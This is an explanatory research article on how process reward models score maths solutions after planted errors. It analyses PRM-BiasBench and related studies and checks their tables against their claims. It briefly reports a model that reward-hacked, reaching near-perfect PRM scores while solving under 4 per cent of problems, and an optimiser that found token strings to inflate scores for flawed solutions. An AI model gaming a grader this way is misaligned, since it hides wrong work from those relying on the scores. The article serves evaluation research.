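# Do reward models penalise injected factual and numeric errors in mathematical reasoning?

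## How reward models score a solution, and what it means to corrupt one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a number, which should be higher for better solutions. In mathematics, the solutions mostly come from large language models, which write out their reasoning line by line before stating an answer. Developers use the scores to choose among answers to the same problem and to train other models. Both uses go wrong if a solution with a mistake scores as well as one without. Researchers therefore plant mistakes by changing something in a solution or its question, then measure how much the score changes.

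Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, illustrate their tests with a school word problem small enough to work through by hand. Jeff's job is 3 miles from home, he walks there and back 5 times a week, and the question is how many miles he walks. A correct solution needs two steps:

- Step 1: The way to work is 3 miles and the way home another 3, so Jeff covers 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day.
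- Step 2: He makes the trip 5 times a week, so he walks 6 × 5 = 30 miles.

A solution divided into steps like this is called a trajectory. We write q for the question and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the steps. Jeff's trajectory has two steps (n = 2) and ends in the answer 30.

### One score for the solution, or one for each step

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score, r = ORM(q, s₁, …, sₙ). Its developers train it on many sampled solutions, each with a label of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Nobody looks at the steps, so a solution that blunders twice and still arrives at 30 gets the label 1. A process reward model (PRM) gives every step a score of its own, usually between 0 and 1:

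rᵢ = PRM(q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

The score of step i depends only on the question and the steps up to and including i. An error planted in step 4 therefore doesn't change the scores of steps 1 to 3, but an error planted in the question can change every score, even though the solution stays the same.

The best-known early PRM comes from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They trained a PRM on these labels and used it for best-of-N, which generates N solutions to a problem with a language model and keeps the one the PRM scores highest. With N at 1,860, the solution it kept had the right answer on 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems.

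Best-of-N is one of several uses of reward models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups these uses by when they happen. While a model is answering, the scores can be used to choose a finished solution or to choose which partial solutions a search should extend. When developers assemble training data, they use the scores to filter out bad solutions. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, so each update makes high-scoring text more likely. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning with a reward after every step. This raised the share of problems that Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved in GSM8K, a standard test set of school maths problems, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent. With an ORM as the source of reward, the model reached 81.8 per cent.

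Best-of-N selection keeps only the highest-scoring solution, so one overrated wrong solution can spoil it. As N grows, it becomes more likely that at least one candidate is wrong in a way the reward model misses. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild case of this with their ORM, whose results on the easiest problems got slightly worse as N grew. Reinforcement learning also changes the model that writes the solutions, pushing it towards whatever scores well.

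### What a step score is an estimate of

Many PRMs learn by the same recipe. Each step in the training data carries a label y, either 1 or 0, and training adjusts the model so as to make the cross-entropy loss small:

loss = −[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

If a fraction p of the steps of a given kind are labelled 1, the average loss on them is smallest when the score r equals p. A well-trained score is therefore the probability that a step is labelled 1, and its meaning depends on what the label records. Two definitions of the label are widely used, and some errors are labelled differently depending on which is used.

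In a step-correctness PRM the label records whether the step is itself right. The target, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) formulates it, is

rᵢ = P(step i contains no error | q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, neutral or negative. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to check, and positive if it also moved the solution forward. All other steps were negative. The labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the training data has no labels for later steps.

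In a success-probability PRM the label records how the solution is likely to turn out:

rᵢ = P(the final answer will be right | q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they labelled steps without human marking. They cut a solution off after step i and had a second language model, the completer, finish it eight times. The soft label is the share of completions that end in the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does. If three of eight completions of Jeff's first step arrive at 30, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels. They can mislead about the step because they also depend on the completer, and a strong completer can recover from an error that would lead a weak one to a wrong answer.

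In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguish PRMs from value models more sharply than most. They define a PRM as judging whether the current step is correct, and use "value model", a term from reinforcement learning, for one that estimates future success. Actual models don't always fit this distinction. Liu and colleagues list some that predict both quantities through two separate outputs. For its own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the Qwen team started with hard Monte Carlo labels, then discarded every solution in which a large language model, acting as judge, placed the error at a different step than the labels did. Tiwari and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as locating the first error and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, another open model, as estimating the probability of success.

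### From step scores to one number

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and so does any test that compares a solution before and after a change. Three rules are common for turning step scores into a trajectory score R:

- last step: R = rₙ
- minimum: R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)
- product: R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The product of step-correctness scores can be read as the probability that every step is right, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined their solution score. The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. The two methods gave similar results in their experiment, 78.2 per cent for the product and 77.6 for the minimum. The product slightly penalises long solutions, even when every step scores the same. Five steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.90, and twenty multiply to 0.67.

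Success probabilities need different handling because each one already takes account of the steps before it. Suppose a three-step solution has scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 and ends in the right answer. The product is 0.4 and the minimum is 0.5, but the probability of success is now 1. The earlier scores were lower because the outcome was still uncertain. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) states formally that the product and the minimum of success probabilities are both biased estimates of whether the answer is right, while the last score is unbiased. The paper's own method multiplies ratios of neighbouring values, which are square roots of the success probabilities to keep sampling variance down. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the correctness of the answer.

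Experiments support matching the rule for combining step scores to the PRM's training target. Feng and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on success probabilities, the last score worked best and the product worst. With a PRM trained on Lightman's human labels, the minimum worked best and the product came close. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had departed from this approach by taking the minimum over success estimates, but Tiwari and colleagues follow it, using the last score for Skywork and the minimum for Qwen.

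The last-step rule can still account for early errors, because the last score is computed from the whole solution, including any error in step 1. How much that error lowers the score depends on what the model learned, whereas under the minimum rule a low score at step 1 guarantees a low R.

### Measuring the effect of a change

The quantity that the tests report is the reward change:

ΔR = R(after the alteration) − R(before it)

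Tiwari and colleagues expect ΔR to be close to zero after a semantics-preserving perturbation, which leaves the reasoning intact. These perturbations include rephrasing, adding words, cutting words and changing the order within a step. ΔR should be strongly negative after a semantics-altering perturbation, which breaks the reasoning. For these, they swap in an unrelated question, change the numbers in the question, insert an unfounded assumption into a step, or remove the question altogether. The first expectation is needed because a model whose scores dropped after any edit would catch every planted error but be useless, since it would also penalise harmless changes.

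Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, instead report the absolute difference between the two scores. This measures how much an input affects the score, but not whether a corruption raises or lowers it.

The size of ΔR also depends on the starting score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a solution that starts at 0.3 can lose at most 0.3, however serious the injected error. The minimum rule tightens this limit for solutions that were already flawed. If one step already scores 0.1, a new error in a different step can lower R by at most 0.1, even if the PRM scores the new error at zero. A small average ΔR may therefore come partly from the choice of starting solutions, so it helps to know how many of them were correct.

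### Where an error sits, what kind it is and how far it reaches

"Semantics-altering" covers changes that have little in common. Some plant an error in a step, where a model can find it by reading the solution. Others change the question, which leaves every line of the solution internally sound but makes it a good answer to a different problem. A model can detect that only by comparing the solution with the question.

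The kind of error also matters, because each kind calls for a different check. Some errors are numeric, such as a calculation error (3 + 3 = 7) or a numeric mismatch, where the question has new numbers but the solution keeps the old ones. Others concern facts or assumptions, such as an unsupported claim that Jeff gets a lift home on Fridays. An inference error can occur even when every number and fact is correct. For example, "He walks 3 miles to work 5 times a week, so he walks 3 × 5 = 15 miles" has correct arithmetic and quotes the question accurately, but it leaves out the walk home, which redoing the arithmetic would not reveal.

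The last difference is whether later steps depend on the error. An error is carried through if later steps build on it, and isolated if they continue as if it had not happened. Test builders who edit one step and leave the rest alone tend to produce isolated errors. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' printed examples, the inserted clause assumes that two quantities, a and b, are both greater than 20, in a problem about a remainder.

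Carried-through errors take more work to build. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one method. A program generates a correct chain of symbolic reasoning from rule templates, picks a step k, and replaces its conclusion with a wrong one of a type that fits the rule used at that step. The earlier steps stay unchanged. A symbolic prover then recomputes every later step as if the wrong conclusion were true, so those steps follow correctly from a false result.

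The clues in the text depend on how far an error is carried through the solution. An isolated error usually leaves a mismatch between neighbouring lines, such as one line ending with 7 and the next beginning with 6. A model that had learned only to compare neighbouring lines would detect this mismatch, but it would miss an error that was carried through, because the lines would agree with each other even though the answer was wrong.

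### Jeff's walk, corrupted four ways

Four variants of Jeff's problem show how these differences interact with the training target.

- **Changed question.** The job is now 8 miles away and Jeff goes 7 times a week, so the right answer is 16 × 7 = 112. The solution still has 3 + 3 = 6 and 6 × 5 = 30.
- **Isolated error.** The question is the original one. Step 1 has 3 + 3 = 7, and step 2 has 6 × 5 = 30 all the same.
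- **Carried-through error.** Step 1 has 3 + 3 = 7, and step 2 has 7 × 5 = 35.
- **Unused assumption.** Step 1 gains the words "assuming that the road to work runs uphill". Everything else stays, including the answer 30.

The scores below are invented to show what an ideal PRM of each type could output. For the success-probability PRM, the score at step 1 is a guess at how often a competent completer would still reach the right answer, and the score at step 2 has to be 1 or 0 because that step states the final answer. For the step-correctness PRM, step 2 gets a 1 whenever its own arithmetic is correct and it quotes the question accurately. Scoring step 2 this way even after an error in step 1 is a convention, since labels in the style of Lightman and colleagues stop at the first error.

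| Variant | Success probability: r₁, r₂ | R, last | R, minimum | Step correctness: r₁, r₂ | R, last | R, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed question | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated error | 0.40, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carried-through error | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unused assumption | 0.95, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 or 1, 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

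When the question is changed, the solution contradicts it and gives the wrong answer, so both ideal PRMs give the solution the lowest possible R under either rule. If a real model's score stays high, that score is wrong by both training targets.

The two PRMs score the isolated error differently. For the success-probability PRM with the last-step rule, ΔR = 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, which is correct because the target is a right final answer and 30 is right. Xu and colleagues define their ideal reward similarly, as the probability that the response produces a correct outcome, so an error that doesn't affect the outcome doesn't lower the reward. An ideal step-correctness PRM must give r₁ = 0 because three plus three is not seven, so with the minimum rule ΔR = 0 − 1 = −1.

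Combining the same step scores with the wrong rule changes the result. If the step-correctness PRM's solution score is taken from the last step instead of the minimum, it doesn't change for either the isolated error or the carried-through one, even though the PRM marked step 1 as wrong in both. If the success-probability PRM's solution score is taken from the minimum, it falls by 0.55 for the isolated error. This fall reflects a risk at step 1 that never materialised, but it could be mistaken for error detection.

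The isolated error also poses a difficulty for the theory. Feng and colleagues define step correctness with a formula that equals 1 whenever the generator could still reach the right answer from that step. From this they derive that the minimum and the product of step-correctness scores are unbiased estimates of whether the answer is right. Jeff's isolated-error solution reaches the right answer, 30, so the formula counts both of its steps as correct, but a human labeller would mark step 1 negative. The derivation holds for the formula, but it applies to human labels only if wrong steps lead to wrong answers.

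Whether the unused assumption is an error depends on the labelling rules. It does not affect the answer, so an ideal success-probability PRM leaves the score unchanged. For a step-correctness PRM, the rules can be finely graded. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels a step good only if everything in it is accurate and easy to verify, and uses a separate middle label, OK, for steps that are correct and verifiable but add little. The question doesn't mention hills, so a strict reader would reject the clause as unverifiable. A lenient one would call it harmless padding, much like the neutral steps that Lightman and colleagues counted as positive when they computed scores, which is why the table lists "0 or 1". A test that requires a large fall in score for every inserted assumption applies the strict reading, so a model trained on lenient labels will fail it because it was trained to accept such steps.

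Some scoring schemes deliberately give the final answer more weight than the steps. In *PRISM* (2026), a method for steering a model's reasoning with PRM scores, the verifier labels each step before the last as +1, 0 or −1 and gives a separate verdict on the final answer. The total stays below 0.3 if that verdict is "incorrect" and is at least 0.5 if it is "correct", and the step labels move the score only within those ranges. Jeff's isolated error therefore could not lower the score below 0.5 as long as the verifier judged his final answer of 30 correct.

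The defence of high scores on isolated errors applies fully only to an ideal success-probability PRM, whose score reflects whether the answer is actually right. A real PRM has to estimate this without an answer key. That is trivial on Jeff's problem, but on an olympiad problem the model may have little to go on except the quality of the reasoning. A visible slip is then evidence against the answer, since slips usually spoil answers, and the score should fall somewhat even though the target is success. A ΔR near zero on an isolated error could therefore come from a model that has established that the answer survives, or from one that missed the error. The carried-through version can help to tell these apart. Its first step is identical but its answer is wrong, so a model that can establish whether the answer survives would give it a low score at the end, while one that missed the error would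 probably leave the score high.

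## PRM-BiasBench: score changes after mismatched numbers and inserted assumptions

PRM-BiasBench pairs solutions to mathematical problems with altered versions of them, so that researchers can compare the scores a PRM gives to each. Tiwari and colleagues first presented it at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), together with PRMProbe, a framework for auditing PRMs by editing their inputs. They reported that rewording hardly affected the scores, while a "substantial fraction" of corrupted solutions kept unchanged or high rewards. They concluded that PRMs can overlook logical errors when a solution stays fluent.

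The perturbations are the first of three tests in Tiwari and colleagues' 2026 ICML paper. In the second, an optimiser searches for token strings that raise the score of a flawed solution, and in the third, a language model trains on PRM scores. Tiwari and colleagues also now draw a bolder conclusion, that current graders "act more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". The pattern behind this conclusion, which they call a "fluency-logic dissociation", is that scores barely change when only the style changes and change inconsistently when the logic breaks. The evidence for this pattern comes from the perturbations, so its strength depends heavily on how the team made them and how far the scores fell.

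### Building the altered solutions

The solutions come from ProcessBench, a public collection of 3,400 step-by-step solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which human experts marked the earliest error if there was one. A language model receives a solution together with a prompt for one kind of alteration, and returns the altered version. Four kinds should leave the meaning intact, and all four edit a step of the solution:

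- Rephrasing. "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together", and the sum 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 stays.
- Increased verbosity. "Divide both sides by 4 to isolate x" grows into two long sentences that restate the equation first.
- Decreased verbosity. A sentence on how one can express the height of a beanstalk shrinks to "After n days, the beanstalk's height is 4 × 2ⁿ".
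- Reordering within a step. Josh has 2 apples and gets two more, and the edited step states the total of 4 before the reason for it.

The other four should break the link between question, reasoning and answer:

- Question shuffling. The solution about Jeff's walk to work now follows a question about the length of a red rope.
- Numerical perturbation. Jeff's job is suddenly 8 miles away, while the solution keeps the old numbers.
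- Reasoning hallucination. A step about finding a remainder on division by 20 gains the sentence "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20, we proceed", and so on.
- Question removal. The PRM receives the solution alone.

The name "numerical perturbation" is a little misleading, because the edit changes only the question. None of the eight perturbations introduces a calculation error such as 3 + 3 = 7, and only the inserted assumption damages the reasoning itself.

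The printed example of increased verbosity contains an error. It starts from 8x = 12, divides both sides by 4 and concludes that x = 3, but dividing by 4 gives 2x = 3, so x = 1.5. The longer version repeats the wrong conclusion, so the edit still preserves the meaning of the original. A PRM would have a ΔR near zero whether it gave both versions a low score or failed to detect the error and gave both a high score. A ΔR near zero therefore shows that the scores are stable under rewording, which is desirable, but not that they are correct.

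GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then checks the edits. For edits meant to preserve meaning, it must confirm that the operations and results are identical, that the logic leads to the same conclusion and that only the wording differs. For edits meant to break the reasoning, it confirms only that the intended corruption is present, either a new assumption or numbers that disagree. People then inspect every pair whose score changed by more than 0.5 in either direction, and the team discards pairs with edits that don't fit their category or with artifacts of text generation.

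This procedure has two weaknesses that can make PRMs look less sensitive to errors than they are. GPT-4o verifies only that an assumption is present, not that it does any harm, and people review only the cases with large score changes. If an inserted assumption is harmless and the score rightly stays the same, ΔR is small and nobody reviews the case. As a result, no person checked most of the cases that count as evidence of insensitivity.

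As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 out of 100 inserted assumptions are harmless and leave the score unchanged, while the other 80 lower it by 0.9 each. The average change is −0.72. If reviewers had removed the harmless ones, it would have been −0.90. The number of harmless cases in the real data is unknown, but the example the team chose to print may well be one.

### How far the scores fell

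Tiwari and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen) and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B (Skywork). The table gives the mean reward change for each perturbation, followed by the standard deviation (SD).

| Perturbation | Qwen: mean ΔR | Skywork: mean ΔR | Qwen: SD | Skywork: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Increased verbosity | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
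| Decreased verbosity | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Question shuffling | −0.32 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Numerical perturbation | −0.85 | −0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning hallucination | −0.78 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Question removal | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Rewording barely changes the scores, although all eight averages are slightly negative. These small falls are a useful control for inserted assumptions, which also make a step longer. Added length alone lowers Skywork's score by 0.03, which leaves about 0.12 of its 0.15 fall to be explained by the content of the assumption. The question edits have no such control because nobody reworded the question while keeping its numbers, so the table doesn't show how much a harmless change to the question moves a PRM's score.

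Mismatched numbers cause the largest score drop in both models. The solution text stays the same, so the drop comes entirely from the change to the question. Qwen's change of −0.85 means it nearly always gives such a solution a much lower score.

Qwen's score falls by 0.85 when the question's numbers are changed, but by only 0.32 when questions are shuffled so that the solution is paired with an unrelated one. This is odd, because a question about a rope is a much cruder mismatch for a solution about Jeff's walk than a question about Jeff with new numbers. One possible explanation is that the changed numbers contradict a specific line (the question has 8 miles and step 1 has 3), whereas the rope question contradicts no line in particular. The averages cannot confirm this guess.

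### What an average of −0.78 can hide

Qwen could have produced an average drop of 0.78 by taking 0.78 off every solution with an inserted assumption, or by taking a full point off 78 per cent of them and nothing off the rest. Anyone who trains a model on these scores needs to know which it is, because the model can learn to make the kind of error that loses no points.

The score changes in the paper have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is much closer to the value expected if the changes were all-or-nothing than if they were equal. If every change were either −1 or 0, the standard deviation would be √(0.78 × 0.22) = 0.41. If every case lost the same amount, it would be zero.

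It is possible to go a step further and put limits on the share of solutions that got off lightly. Write u = 1 + ΔR, so that u is 0 for a solution that fell from 1 to 0 and u is 1 for a solution that lost nothing. As long as no score went up, u lies between 0 and 1, and then two inequalities hold for every single case:

2u² − u ≤ [1 if the case lost half a point or less, otherwise 0] ≤ 3u − 2u²

Averaged over all cases, the middle term is the share of solutions that lost half a point or less. For Qwen and inserted assumptions, the mean of u is 0.22 and the mean of u² is 0.22² + 0.35² = 0.171. The share therefore lies between 2 × 0.171 − 0.22 = 0.12 and 3 × 0.22 − 2 × 0.171 = 0.32. One mixture that fits both reported figures has 68 per cent of the solutions losing a full point, 20 per cent losing half a point and 12 per cent losing nothing.

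The same calculation gives 2 to 28 per cent for mismatched numbers and 49 to 87 per cent for shuffled questions. Even at the lower bound, about half of the solutions that Qwen scored under an unrelated question lost no more than half a point. The workshop abstract's "substantial fraction" fits Qwen's results on shuffled questions well. It fits the results on inserted assumptions less well, though 12 per cent would still be a lot for a model meant to supply training rewards.

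These limits depend on reported figures that look imprecise. All eight standard deviations for the meaning-altering perturbations are multiples of 0.05. If the last digits were random, this would happen in about one in 390,000 tables, so the team probably rounded these entries more coarsely than to the two decimal places shown. If the standard deviation for inserted assumptions could be anywhere from 0.325 to 0.375, the range for that perturbation widens to between 9 and 35 per cent.

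### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The conclusion of the 2026 paper does not match the table. Tiwari and colleagues write that Qwen detects some reasoning errors but misses mismatches between question and solution, and that Skywork shows the opposite pattern. In the table, however, Qwen's score falls further than Skywork's when questions are shuffled (0.32 against 0.20) and when numbers are changed (0.85 against 0.45), which also creates a mismatch between question and solution. Skywork's score falls further only when the question is missing.

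The caption to the plots of these results also conflicts with the table, but on a different point. It describes Qwen as strongly penalising numerical inconsistencies but says it "misses hallucinations", yet Qwen's mean score change for hallucinations is −0.78, the second-largest fall in the table. The caption also describes Skywork as penalising all the corruptions more evenly and more weakly than Qwen, which fits the table better, except for question removal.

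A single misprint would not explain all these discrepancies. If the two models' hallucination figures were swapped, Qwen would have −0.15, as the caption implies, but Skywork would have −0.78, which is hardly weak or even. If Qwen's hallucination and shuffling figures were swapped, the caption would roughly fit, but Qwen would be good at spotting unrelated questions, and the conclusion would be further off than before. Swapping the two models' shuffling figures would make the conclusion fit better but leave the caption wrong.

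In the lay summary for ICML 2026, Tiwari and colleagues repeat that the graders "often miss deliberately corrupted reasoning", but they give no results for each model and no correction, so the conflict between the table and the text remains. They have released the dataset and their code, so anyone who can run two 7-billion-parameter models could rescore the pairs to check. For now the table seems the better guide to Qwen and inserted assumptions, because it gives actual numbers and the remark in the conclusion that Qwen detects some reasoning errors gives it some support. On shuffled questions, the table contradicts the text without other support, and the ranking of the two models is best left open.

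### How far could Skywork's score fall?

If the table is right, the models differ most on inserted assumptions, where Qwen's score changes by −0.78 and Skywork's by −0.15. The starting score limits how far a score can fall, and the table lists only the changes, so this gap doesn't establish that Skywork is a fifth as sensitive to these errors. Qwen's model card defines the step reward as the probability that the model classifies a marker after the step as positive, so the reward cannot drop below zero.

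Scores cannot fall below zero, so the average starting score must be at least as large as the average fall. For Qwen, that means at least 0.85 on the solutions with changed numbers. Tiwari and colleagues use the minimum rule for Qwen, so an average that high means that Qwen marked down no step in most of these solutions. Either the team started mainly from good solutions, or Qwen overrated a fair number of the flawed ones in ProcessBench.

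For Skywork the corresponding limit is only 0.45, so its result on mismatched numbers is hard to interpret. If its starting scores averaged 0.9, a fall of 0.45 means solutions with the wrong numbers kept half their score on average. If they averaged 0.45, every such solution fell to zero and Skywork made no mistakes. The standard deviation of 0.30 does not rule out the second case, because starting scores that varied widely around 0.45 would produce that spread even if every solution fell to zero.

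The low starting scores cannot explain everything, though. The estimates below give the share of Skywork's score that remained after each perturbation. They assume that its average starting score was about the same for each one, which is reasonable if the team altered the same solutions in different ways.

| Skywork's average starting score, if it was | Kept after mismatched numbers | Kept after an inserted assumption | Kept after question shuffling |
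|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% | 67% | 56% |
| 0.60 | 25% | 75% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 44% | 81% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 84% | 79% |

Whatever their starting score from Skywork, solutions with an inserted assumption kept at least two thirds of it on average, and solutions paired with an unrelated question (question shuffling) kept more than half. Starting scores can explain the result on mismatched numbers and some of the gap between Skywork and Qwen, but they cannot explain Skywork's insensitivity to inserted assumptions. By the same calculation, solutions scored by Qwen, which started at an average of 0.85 or more, kept between 8 and 22 per cent of their score after an inserted assumption and between 62 and 68 per cent after question shuffling.

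The evidence that Skywork started with lower scores than Qwen is thin and mixed. For their second test, Tiwari and colleagues recorded both models' scores, before any attack, on flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American school competition. On eight solutions from 2024, Skywork averaged 0.287 and Qwen 0.658. On eight from 2025, Skywork averaged higher, at 0.320 to Qwen's 0.287. Because there were only sixteen solutions and all were flawed, these scores reveal little about how either model scores good ones.

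Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained several PRMs on different kinds of labels and counted how many correct solutions each one passed, meaning that it flagged no step as wrong. On the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, two PRMs trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels passed only 28 to 42 per cent of the correct solutions, while a PRM trained on human labels passed 86 to 87 per cent. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data, which also has Monte Carlo labels, passed 94 and 95 per cent, so training a model to estimate success evidently doesn't determine whether its scores start low on hard problems. None of these models is Skywork, and one flagged step doesn't imply a low last score, which is the score that counts for Skywork.

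The simplest remedy would be to divide each fall by the starting score, or to report the scores before and after, so that readers have a number instead of this argument.

### An assumption that changes nothing

A second reason to be careful with Skywork's −0.15 is that Tiwari and colleagues treat Skywork as a success-probability PRM, and their example of a hallucination doesn't change the answer. If a leaves remainder 3 on division by 20 and b leaves remainder 4, their sum leaves remainder 7 whether a is 3, 23 or 103. Assuming that both numbers exceed 20 is unjustified, but in a case like this it cannot make the result wrong.

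The argument also holds for less mild assumptions, because the perturbation adds a sentence to one step and leaves the later steps unchanged. Whatever the sentence says, the final answer stays the same, so the ideal ΔR is zero, as it was for the uphill road in Jeff's problem. A modest fall is defensible in a real PRM, but −0.15 doesn't count as a failure by the standard the model was trained on.

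Qwen should penalise the wrong step, so its score change of −0.78 is consistent with its training target, at least if the training labels were strict about unsupported claims.

The rules for combining step scores, the minimum for Qwen and the last step for Skywork, widen the gap further. Suppose both PRMs score each step of a three-step solution at 0.95, then return 0.20, 0.85 and 0.80 after an assumption is inserted into step 1. The minimum rule lowers R from 0.95 to 0.20, so ΔR is −0.75, while the last-step rule lowers it to 0.80, so ΔR is −0.15. These are almost exactly the two averages in the table, even though the step scores are identical. The effect would be weaker for solutions whose lowest score falls on the final step, which Zhang and colleagues found to be common among existing PRMs. But because each model has its own rule, the table does not show how much of the gap comes from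 what the models detect and how much comes from how the test combines their scores.

Neither the training target nor the combining rule explains the results on shuffled questions. A success-probability PRM and a step-correctness PRM should both bring the score close to zero, but both tested models kept more than half of it. Mismatched numbers are just as wrong by both standards. Qwen does well on them, and how well Skywork does depends on the starting scores, which are unknown. If the table is accurate, the unrelated questions are the clearest evidence in PRM-BiasBench that these models miss errors. The inserted assumptions are the weakest evidence, although they sound like a more worrying kind of error.

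### Do these PRMs detect fluency?

A PRM that measured only fluency would give Jeff's solution the same score whether his job was 3 or 8 miles away, because the solution's text doesn't change and both versions of the question read equally smoothly. Instead, Qwen's score drops by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. These drops are the largest effect in the study, and they contradict the claim that the models are fluency detectors, if that claim is taken literally.

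The design also cannot show that a PRM rewards fluency, because none of the eight perturbations varies it. The rephrased, padded and shortened steps are all fluent, and so are the inserted assumptions. A suitable test could, for instance, give a correct solution clumsy wording and broken grammar and check whether it scores below a fluent but wrong one. The rewording results do show that the scores ignore differences between fluent styles, but a verifier of reasoning should ignore them too.

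The evidence supports a weaker form of the dissociation. Scores that hardly change under rewording can also fail to change much when the question no longer fits the solution, which is a defect in a model that developers use to grade reasoning. This doesn't show that the scores come from fluency, because they might instead depend on whether each line follows from the one before it, or on whether the steps resemble steps that were usually right in the training data. The paper's strongest other evidence is a model that learned to get near-perfect PRM scores while solving less than 4 per cent of its problems, but that result concerns text that training had shaped to score well.

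Agrawal (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, proposes a cause that would produce something close to what Tiwari and colleagues describe. Positive labels outnumber negative ones in the step-level training data, and many labels are noisy. A PRM trained on such data with cross-entropy tends to inherit the imbalance and to reward steps for being fluent and locally plausible. If nine in ten training steps carry the label 1, a PRM that cannot tell whether a given step is right will minimise its loss by scoring it at 0.9. Scores are therefore high by default, and only steps that resemble those labelled 0 score lower. Contradictory numbers may resemble such steps more than an out-of-place solution does, since a solution that is correct for its own question consists of steps that looked right throughout training. On this account, the PRM gives flawed steps high scores because it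 has not learned to score them lower, not because it measures fluency.

These results come from only two PRMs, and both have the same base model. Skywork's model card lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, as its base, and Zhang and colleagues started their 7-billion-parameter PRM from the same model. The Qwen team also released a 72-billion-parameter PRM, which would have been a natural third test. Results from two PRMs with one base model are weak evidence about current PRMs in general. The shared base does help in comparing the two with each other, because the underlying language model is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.63 on inserted assumptions. The remaining possible explanations are the training labels, the training target and the rule for combining the step scores.

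## Changing or removing the question while the solution stays the same

In PRM-BiasBench, an unrelated question about a rope oddly lowered Qwen's score less than a question about Jeff with new numbers did. Xu and colleagues, at Salesforce AI Research, had already found the same order with a different PRM in February 2025. They concluded that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is internally consistent and only slightly on whether it answers the question. They also tested whether edits to the question change the solution that best-of-N picks, which PRM-BiasBench does not test.

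### Six edits and four reward models

Three of the edits keep the solution unchanged and remove the question, replace it with one from another problem (shuffling), or replace its numbers with random ones. The other three keep the question and remove the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or everything except the boxed final answer.

Two of the reward models are Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger is the Skywork model from PRM-BiasBench. The other two are an ORM and a PRM from the RLHFlow project, both built on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and GaoKao-2023-En, a set of English versions of Chinese university entrance questions. For the PRMs, the trajectory score is always the last step's score.

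Xu and colleagues had a small Qwen mathematics model write 32 solutions to each question, and scored them with Skywork-1.5B before and after each edit. They published the absolute changes in score as density plots without averages, which show the order of the effects more clearly than their size. Removing the question changed the scores least, shuffling had a moderate effect, and random numbers had the largest effect of the three, especially on GSM8K. Among the cuts to the solution, leaving only the boxed answer changed the scores most, and removing the last half often changed them more than removing the first half.

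Removing the question barely changes reward models' scores, but inconsistent numbers or missing steps do change them. Xu and colleagues argue that if the scores depended on whether a solution solves the problem, removing the question would change them a lot. They infer that reward models "prioritize structural consistency over causal correctness", where causal correctness means that the reasoning follows from the question. They suggest training reward models on counterfactual tasks to correct this.

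### What a perfect grader would do

The argument assumes that a good grader would be lost without the question. Xu and colleagues define the ideal reward as the probability that the solution is correct given the question, and from this definition one can work out the best possible score when the question is missing:

r(y) = Σ P(q | y) × P(y is correct | q)

Here y is the solution, and the sum runs over every question q that could have led to it, with each question weighted by its probability given y. If the solution repeats the facts of its question, only one question is likely, and the score is almost the same as before.

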